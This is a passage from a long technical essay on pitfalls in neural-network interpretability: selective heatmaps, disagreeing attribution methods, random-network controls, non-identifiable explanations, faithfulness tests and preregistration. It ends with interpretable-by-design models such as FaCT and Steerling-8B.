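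Chen cites a related finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders also score well on the usual measures when they are trained on transformers with random weights. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature that is active on every "dog" could have an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. The result doesn't undermine the Dallas swap, since a random network wouldn't answer "Austin". But readable features aren't evidence of learned concepts unless they score better than features from a random network.

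Chen proposes a similar comparison for labels, using ordinary passages cut at random positions so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. A scorer had to predict the feature's activity on each token. The best rule based on position alone reached a correlation of 0.015. Jev, a commercial model, reached 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 when Chen gave each feature another feature's label. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with the swapped ones. So the labels contain information about when the features are active, but far from enough to predict it precisely. A separate test, such as the California swap, would be needed to show what the features do.

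## How an explanation can be fitted to a known answer

An analyst arrives at the labels on an attribution graph or in a semantic dictionary after many choices about what to explain, how to compute the explanation and how to read the result. The analyst usually makes these choices knowing what the network answered.

| Stage | Choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What to explain | Network | GoogLeNet, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful |
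| | Layer | The one readable layer of the CoinRun agent |
| | Image or prompt | The quarter or so of Haiku's prompts for which graphs gave satisfying insight |
| | Class | "Great white shark" as the alternative to "grey whale", which shares most of its features |
| How to compute it | Method | Integrated gradients, which give each input of min(1, a + b) 0.5 where plain gradients give 0 |
| | Settings | Smoothed gradients, which removed the checkerboard from GoogLeNet's heatmaps |
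| | Number of groups | Two groups, for a dog's head against a cat's, or three, for one kind of ear against another |
| How to read it | Label | "Say Austin", for a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas |
| | Story | The agent wants the coin, because the coin raises its value estimate |

Someone has to make each of these choices, and most were made for good reasons. They become a problem when the analyst can see the resulting explanation before settling on an option. With just two options for each of the nine choices, one decision by the network has 2⁹ = 512 possible explanations, and readers normally see one. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology. They warn that looking at visualisations can work like a Rorschach test, reinforcing what the researcher already believes.

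Researchers tend to demonstrate heatmaps on the correct label, so the choice of class is easy to overlook. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a husky, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two look essentially the same, yet a reader who saw only the first might take it as an explanation of how the network recognised the dog.

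### Forty meaningless heatmaps

Suppose an analyst applies 4 attribution methods to each of a network's 10 layers. None of the 40 heatmaps is meaningful, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking convincing by accident. On average, two will look convincing, and the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

Heatmaps of the same photograph are unlikely to be independent, and the result depends on how closely they are related.

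| Relation between the heatmaps | Chance that at least one looks convincing |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% |
| The four methods always match within a layer, and layers are independent | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% |
| All 40 always match | 5% |

The average number of convincing heatmaps is two in every row. Correlation makes an accidental success less likely, but when one occurs, others occur with it. In the second row, a layer that looks convincing under one method looks convincing under all four, so the analyst can truthfully report that four methods agree. If some methods tend to look convincing where others don't, the chance of an accidental success can rise above 87 per cent.

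The 5 per cent figure is invented, and it is far too low for some methods. Guided Backpropagation produced much the same image of a bird whether the network's weights were trained or random, so an analyst using it would have needed only one attempt. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk from selection, but it does not help when a method outlines the object every time.

### When methods disagree

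An analyst who runs several methods must also decide what to do when they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. They paid little attention to differences in the attribution values, which are on different scales.

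The researchers turned these concerns into measures. In an invented example, two methods explain why a model refused a loan.

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy, for refusal | Bankruptcy, against refusal |
| 2 | Salary, against refusal | Credit score, against refusal |
| 3 | Credit score, against refusal | Age, for refusal |

Two of the three features are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only bankruptcy has the same rank on both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only credit score has the same sign on both, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.

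Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement and signed rank agreement on the 11 most important words were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher for a network that assesses criminal defendants from seven facts about them, but the researchers compared the top five of those seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71 per cent of their features on average.

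The results for images depended on whether the methods ranked whole regions of a photograph or individual pixels. The correlation was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate importance by altering the input many times and here ranked regions, and 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the data about defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair estimates the effect of a small change, and the second estimates the contribution compared with a baseline. Picard and colleagues' deletion tests on linear models divided the methods in the same way. Both pairs may be right about what they measure, so an analyst who hasn't decided which of the two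 to measure can pick whichever result they prefer.

To see how people make this choice, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant, and told them to assume that the model's prediction of "high risk" was correct. When participants saw a disagreement, they gave three main reasons for preferring one explanation:

- The method had a better theory behind it or was more recent (33 per cent).
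- The explanation matched their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

The second reason amounts to fitting an explanation to a known answer, because participants had been told the right answer and chose the explanation that made more sense of it. Participants who preferred one method's theory may have been mistaken, but their preference didn't depend on what the method showed in a particular case.

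The paper's summary reports that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way to resolve disagreements. That is 12 people, since the figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. The other two said they would measure how well each explanation matched the model.

Agreement between explanation methods should not be the goal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes such agreement part of a network's training, so that developers can set how much they want. This training might make the network easier to explain, or it might only lead the methods to make the same mistakes.

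### Cherry-picking that resembles chance

When several explanations of a decision are valid, a company can choose the most convenient one. Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice this. They used counterfactual explanations of a model trained on Adult, a standard set of census records. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A program called DiCE generated the explanations by replacing one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record, then two features, and so on until the model's decision changed.

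In half the runs, DiCE could change any feature. In the other half, the researchers stopped it from changing sensitive ones such as sex and marital status, as a company trying to hide discrimination might. They used 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people, counting fewer changes as a better explanation. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted run scored better than the unrestricted one. An auditor who saw a single score could not tell whether it came from manipulation or an ordinary choice of seed.

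Someone who could repeat both procedures many times would probably still notice a difference, because the restricted runs did better in only a quarter of the pairs. A larger audit also helps. In one example, a company claimed to prefer the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided sensitive features. An audit of 10 people found nothing wrong, but an audit of 100 found 8 explanations that broke the stated rule.

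The scores also don't depend on which features an explanation mentions. An auditor with access to the unrestricted program could count how often it mentions sex or marital status and compare that with the company's explanations, which never mention either.

Hinns and colleagues tested no heatmaps or feature pictures, so their figures don't apply to those, but their argument about disclosure does. A reader who reruns a published procedure can confirm that it produces the published explanation, but can't tell how many other procedures someone tried first. Selection may do more harm with heatmaps than with counterfactuals. Every valid counterfactual changes the model's decision, so a cherry-picked one is true but leaves out something important. A heatmap has no such guarantee, so the one an analyst selects may be wrong.

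### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, which is the same error as picking one heatmap out of 40.

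*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise using BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for components of its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some components passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. They left out the correction on purpose and expect that including it would remove these results.

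A second result, which is harder to dismiss, comes from probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. With 1,000 sentences, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Guessing was too low a standard because even random layers preserve traces of words like "awful", which a probe can use to predict sentiment.

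Some results do pass the comparison with random networks. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random versions. In another model, the last layers contained more information about where places are than random layers did.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the earlier cases provide an example of each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
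|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, sample or settings, or the analyst ran many tests without correcting for them | A new random seed changed a heatmap for "match stick" |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Logical formulas for neurons had an average fit of 0.099 out of 1 |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Both the coin and the end wall could account for success on ordinary CoinRun levels |
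| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analyst measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Attribution to a value estimate became a claim about what the agent wants |

The random BERT shows the first and last of these. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks catches many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind won't resolve it.

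### Several explanations that fit equally well

The paper's smallest example has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal copies of it, A and B. The output is 1 if either copy is 1, which for these values equals min(1, a + b). An analyst could propose that the network works through A, through B or through both, and test each proposal by ablating whatever it leaves out.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
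|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three proposals match the network's ordinary behaviour. Choosing the simplest proposal would eliminate "both", the correct one, and couldn't decide between A and B because they are interchangeable. The interventions in the last two columns show which proposal is correct. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the proposals.

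Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations for a network small enough to search in full in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They could read the neurons in each of these parts as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all.

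They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. They changed a value inside the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 successful placements in total. So two different accounts of what a network computes can both pass even a test based on interventions.

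These totals overstate the practical problem somewhat, because they count the same algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in different neurons. It is also uncertain how they would change in real networks. They rose steeply with network size but fell when the researchers trained the network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four, and large language models are both much bigger and trained on far more tasks.

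Non-identifiability, where many explanations pass the same test, makes it easier to fit an explanation to a known answer and harder to notice that someone has. The convincing heatmap among the 40 was an accident, which a second test would probably reveal. But an analyst who picks a favourite from thousands of explanations of XOR can truthfully report that it passed a strict test.

### The case against untested explanations

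Critics don't count an explanation as a finding if no result could have refuted it. Leavitt and Morcos improve a single claim step by step to show what they would accept.

1. Neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks function. This is too vague to test.
2. If such neurons are important, some should exist. This could be false, but finding them doesn't show that they do anything.
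3. If networks need them for the best accuracy, ablating them should lower it. This predicts the result of an intervention.
4. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for more selective neurons. If the network instead represents curves by combinations of neurons, removing those combinations should do more damage.

The last version includes a competing explanation and a result that would support it. The Labrador explanation, published without an intervention to test it, barely goes beyond the second step.

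Leavitt and Morcos also cite neurons that looked important and turned out not to be. One study found a neuron in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text, but when other researchers ablated it, the model detected sentiment almost as well. Other neurons might have carried the same information. In separate work, however, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on every neuron that favoured particular classes. This did little harm to the networks' performance, and some performed better.

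Rudin's objection applies even to explanations that predict a model's output well. She argues that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and that users can't tell when to trust one that is wrong a tenth of the time. An explanation may also predict the right output for a reason the model didn't use. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data she discusses, so an explanation based on race could predict a defendant's risk score quite accurately even if the model never used race. She concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly.

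The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems. The statement "Replacing the Texas features with California ones makes Haiku answer Sacramento" leaves out most of what Haiku does, but it isn't wrong. The example about race is more serious, because the explanation gets the model's reasons wrong and testing the explanation's predictions on ordinary cases wouldn't reveal the error.

### The case for exploring first

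Defenders of interpretability research reply that selection is a normal part of discovery. The baseball test was fair no matter how many icons Carter and colleagues had looked at first. The critics largely accept this. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and the *Dead Salmons* paper exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. But the defence applies only to explanations that are later tested, and selection can affect the test as well. An analyst who tries 40 interventions and reports the most impressive has the same problem as one who picks the best of 40 heatmaps.

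The other main defence is that a feature can be useful without being a perfect detector, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argued about neurons. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on computer code. Strengthening its features for regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text, improved a language model's performance on tasks that required regular expressions. This did not require proof that the features responded to nothing else or that no other features would have worked. Méloux and colleagues likewise allow that people who want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

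A feature that is useful in one setting may not be useful in another. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat conversations, but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They think causal methods produce more testable claims than heatmaps, but add that many proposed features influence several behaviours at once and have inconsistent effects on similar inputs.

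This is a problem for the second defence. If a feature may be imperfect, its defender can excuse any failed intervention as an imperfection, and the claim again becomes impossible to refute. The defender can avoid this by stating the expected failure rate before the test. The claim "this channel responds to floppy ears nine times out of ten" allows for some failures, but a few dozen new photographs could still show that it is false.

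## Which checks separate a faithful explanation from a fitted one

Researchers tested most of the explanations described so far, but a fitted explanation could have passed some of these tests much more easily than others.

| Claim | Prediction fixed before the test? | Intervention on the original network? | Control | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet: a floppy-ear detector raised the Labrador score | No test published | No | None | A plausible account |
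| GoogLeNet: one detector serves baseball stitching and sharks' mouths | Yes | Image only | Patches of noise | The change of label, in about two of five photographs |
| CoinRun: a feature detects buzzsaws | Implied by the label | Yes, feature deleted | Other causes of death | The label, for about 39 per cent of the detection |
| CoinRun: the coin raises the value estimate | No | Game levels only | Ordinary levels | At most, an effect beside the end wall |
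| VGG-16: a watermark helped the network recognise a safe | None stated | Yes, 20 channels ablated | Same procedure on swimming trunks | A contribution, apparently not decisive |
| Inception v3: Guided Backpropagation shows what the network learned | Yes, scrambling should change the heatmap | Yes, weights scrambled | Edge detector | Little, for photographs of one centred object |
| Inception V1: optimised pictures show what activates a channel | Yes, people had to choose a photograph | Image only | No pictures, or real photographs | Some help, but less than photographs give |
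| ResNet-50: generated images reveal trojans | Yes, researchers planted the answers | Yes, by planting them | Guessing | Some triggers, with no method above 50 per cent |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Dallas" leads to "Austin" through Texas | Labels and groups only | Yes, features swapped | Features for other places | The two-step route, but not its normal share |

Claims about internal features held up best when researchers changed the feature itself and predicted a specific result, such as death by buzzsaw or the word "Sacramento". No row in the table is satisfactory in every column, so a better test would have to combine the checks.

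### Faithful to which interventions?

A test needs a definition of faithfulness that a result can violate. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define an attribution as faithful for a given model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: for each intervention in the family, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. Here Δ is the measured change in the output, and Δ̂ is the change implied by the attribution scores alone, calculated without running the altered model.
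- Validity: the model's training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Researchers have to name the family of interventions they are testing because an attribution can match the effect of one intervention but not another. In the earlier example, min(1, a + b), two standard methods give opposite errors when both inputs are 1.

| Change | Measured fall in output | Fall predicted by integrated gradients | Fall predicted by activation times gradient |
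|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove both inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, integrated gradients match only the effect of removing both inputs, and activation times gradient matches only the effect of removing one. With a tolerance of 1, both methods pass every check, so researchers also need to set the tolerance before they see the errors.

Even after averaging the errors, which method scores better depends on how often the test removes one input or both. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the predicted and measured changes. If a test removes one input half the time and both inputs the other half, infidelity is 0.125 for integrated gradients and 0.5 for activation times gradient. If it removes one input nine times out of ten and both the rest of the time, the figures are 0.225 and 0.1, so activation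 times gradient has the lower infidelity.

An attribution can also have the wrong label for a variable even when it predicts every effect correctly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. They therefore set separate requirements for how accurate the description is and how much of the output the explanation covers.

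### Testing the floppy-ear channel

The claim "this channel detects floppy ears and raises the Labrador score" covers both what the channel detects and how it affects the score, and either part could be right when the other is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original analysis of 50 photographs gave the channel an average attribution of 3 to the Labrador score.

1. Write down the predictions and the results that would refute them. Ablating the channel should lower the Labrador score by 3 on average, and the claim fails if the average fall is below 2 or above 4. Covering the ears should at least halve the channel's activation. This rules out a story or threshold chosen to suit the result.
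2. Collect 200 photographs of Labradors that nobody used in the analysis, from a source chosen beforehand. This rules out a claim that holds only for the photographs that suggested it.
3. Cover the ears in one copy of each photograph. In other copies, cover equal areas of the snout and the flank with the same kind of patch. If the channel's activation falls just as much in these copies, the channel may be responding to fur, to whole heads or to the patch itself.
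4. Ablate the channel, then separately ablate each of 20 other channels with similar activation. This rules out general damage as the reason for the fall in the score. If the chosen channel were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest fall.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on 20 null models with random weights, including the search for a floppy-ear channel. If more than one of them passes, the procedure is too likely to find such a channel in any network.
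6. Show raters examples that activate the channel strongly and moderately, mixed with examples from other channels, and ask for a description. Don't tell them the claim or the network's labels. Then ask other people to use the description to predict which new pictures activate the channel, including pictures of spaniels, lop-eared rabbits and draped brown cloth. This rules out a name that comes from the analyst's knowledge of the answer.
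7. Report every run, including abandoned ones and changes of settings. This lets readers see whether the published result was the best of many attempts.

The ears might still affect the score through other channels, while this channel affects it for a different reason. Combining the two interventions can reveal whether this is the case.

| Average Labrador score | Ears visible | Ears covered | Effect of covering |
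|---|---|---|---|
| Channel intact | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Channel ablated | 7 | 6 | −1 |

Ablating the channel lowers the score by 3, as predicted, but only when the ears are visible. The ablation also reduces the effect of covering the ears from 4 to 1, so about three quarters of that effect depends on the channel. If the ears and the channel acted separately, covering the ears after the ablation would still lower the score by 4, from 7 to 3.

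Excluding the null models, the interventions take about 5,000 runs of GoogLeNet, a small network. The raters would probably cost more than the computing.

### Checklists and preregistration

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies in July 2026. It covers:

- the model and the output under study
- what counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or recolouring of the heatmap
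- the baseline
- how the method represents a feature's absence
- the path or sampling method
- the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
- the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
- the result of a test with scrambled weights or shuffled labels
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failures that might apply

With this information, another researcher could reproduce the heatmap and see which question it answers. But the ten items don't include a prediction fixed in advance or a count of the settings the researchers tried. An analyst who drew 40 heatmaps could truthfully complete the checklist for the most convincing one. The analyst could also choose the faithfulness measure afterwards. The survey cites a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranks last by another.

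When researchers preregister a study, they publish a dated plan with their hypothesis, data, analysis and criterion for failure before they collect the results. Readers can then distinguish what an explanation predicted from what it was designed to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make the same distinction between an explanation's accuracy (its fit to the data available when it was proposed) and its fruitfulness (its success on data that were not yet available). They compare these to a model's performance on training and test data.

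A dated plan also exposes excuses added later. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. Suppose that the floppy-ear channel responds to a fur-coloured spoon, a result to which the explanation had given a probability of 0.1. Changing the description to "floppy ears or fur-coloured spoons" raises that probability to 0.9, a gain of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the exception adds 10 bits of complexity, it isn't worth making. After four such spoons, the gain is about 12.7 bits and the original description needs revising, perhaps to something simpler such as "fur texture". The verdict depends on how researchers measure complexity, for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several options.

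Preregistration is easier to evade in this field than in medicine, because anyone can download GoogLeNet, run the test in private and then register the prediction that worked. It would be safer if someone else supplied the photographs after the plan was public, much as the organisers of the trojan competition kept four triggers secret until the end.

### Objections to the test

Ablation can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the score may fall because the state is unusual rather than because evidence was removed. Zero is an ordinary value for a channel after ReLU, but it may be unusual alongside the other activations for a dog's head. The control channels help because ablating them also creates unusual combinations. One can also replace the channel's activations with those from a photograph of a dog with upright ears. This keeps the values realistic, though the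 combination is still artificial.

Deletion scores for heatmaps face the same objection. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called "remove and retrain" (ROAR). Researchers mask the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, train a new network on the masked images, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels masked. Training makes the masked images familiar to the new network, but that network may rely on clues that the original ignored, so ROAR is weaker evidence about how the original made a particular decision. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because every setting requires new training.

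Backup routes, such as GoogLeNet's other floppy-ear detectors, create the opposite problem by hiding a real cause. Researchers can ablate the whole group, and can also restore one channel afterwards. In min(1, a + b), for example, restoring either input to 1 when both are 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so each input is sufficient although neither is necessary.

The plan should list the suspected backup routes in advance, so that an analyst can't blame backup routes for whatever negative result appears. If ablating all the listed routes lowers the score no more than ablating control groups of the same size, the claim has failed.

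Even a clear pass applies only to the conditions tested. If the explanation correctly predicts the result for all 200 photographs, the true failure rate for photographs from the same source is probably below 1.5 per cent, since at that rate there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.985²⁰⁰). This estimate does not apply to drawings or photographs from an unusual angle. Similarly, no number of ordinary CoinRun levels could have shown whether the agent was heading for the coin or the end wall, because the coin was always at the end wall. Testing Labradors with their ears hidden and other animals with floppy ears is therefore more useful than adding photographs of the same kind.

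### Networks built to be explained

Researchers can also make the explanation part of the network's calculation, instead of estimating contributions afterwards. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network and passing only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The class scores therefore depend entirely on the autoencoder's features, which they call concepts. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and each concept's activation can be divided exactly among the pixels.

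An exact sum does not guarantee agreement with ablation. In its simplest form, a B-cos unit with weights w of length 1 outputs

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|.

If w = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (3, 4), the output is the dot product, 4.8, times the cosine, 0.96, or about 4.6, and each input contributes about 2.3. But removing the first input lowers the output by about 3.2, and removing the second lowers it by about 2.7. These effects differ from the contributions because removing one input also changes the cosine that multiplies the other.

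Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their measure of each concept's contribution by deleting concepts from most to least important on 400 photographs. The class score and accuracy fell faster than with two other measures of importance. In early layers, much of the steep fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image, and disappeared when the researchers left those concepts in place. Their ranking still did better than the others.

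Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks reduced their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 per cent and increased the time to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to at most 112. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts more interpretable than ordinary B-cos channels, but gave some concepts low ratings. The researchers acknowledge that a faithful contribution doesn't make a concept interpretable. Naming the concepts also remains a separate problem. In one example, the researchers named six concepts by choosing the best of an automatic tool's top three suggestions for each, and the concept for limbs was still named "flexible".

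Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet their own conditions. Just before its output layer, the model's internal state is the sum of three parts: a weighted sum of more than 33,000 named concepts, a weighted sum of about three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, like GoogLeNet's last layer, so each word's score divides exactly among the three parts. But Madsen and colleagues fixed the concepts' names before training and taught the model to recognise those concepts in labelled text, so nobody could choose a name to suit a particular answer.

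Steerling-8B also learned by filling in masked words, so masking a word produces the kind of input it was trained on, as the validity condition requires. But its word attributions use integrated gradients along a path from the mask to the word, and the points in between are blends of the two that did not appear in training. Only a test can show whether these attributions predict the effect of masking a word.

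On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6 per cent, compared with 57.8 for six other models of similar size. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five others. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so these gaps don't show how much interpretability alone reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concepts, and concluded that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. However, the concept module made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models, and they acknowledge that this distorts the trend.

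Concepts reportedly account for 89 per cent of the instruction-tuned model's output scores, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 2, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would still be 89 per cent, but named concepts would account for only 22 per cent. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100 per cent, but in a trial this harmed the model's abilities too much.

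The first version of Steerling-8B also responded poorly when the researchers tried to steer it by strengthening a concept. Roughly a third of concepts, mainly the less frequent ones, never became active at any strength. The researchers say this happened because the model had never encountered this intervention in training, which violates their own validity condition. After further training that included the intervention, the average score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

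Madsen and colleagues don't claim the whole model is understandable. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is. A user could learn that a concept for dog breeds made the word "Labrador" more likely, but would need a separate test to find out what activated that concept.
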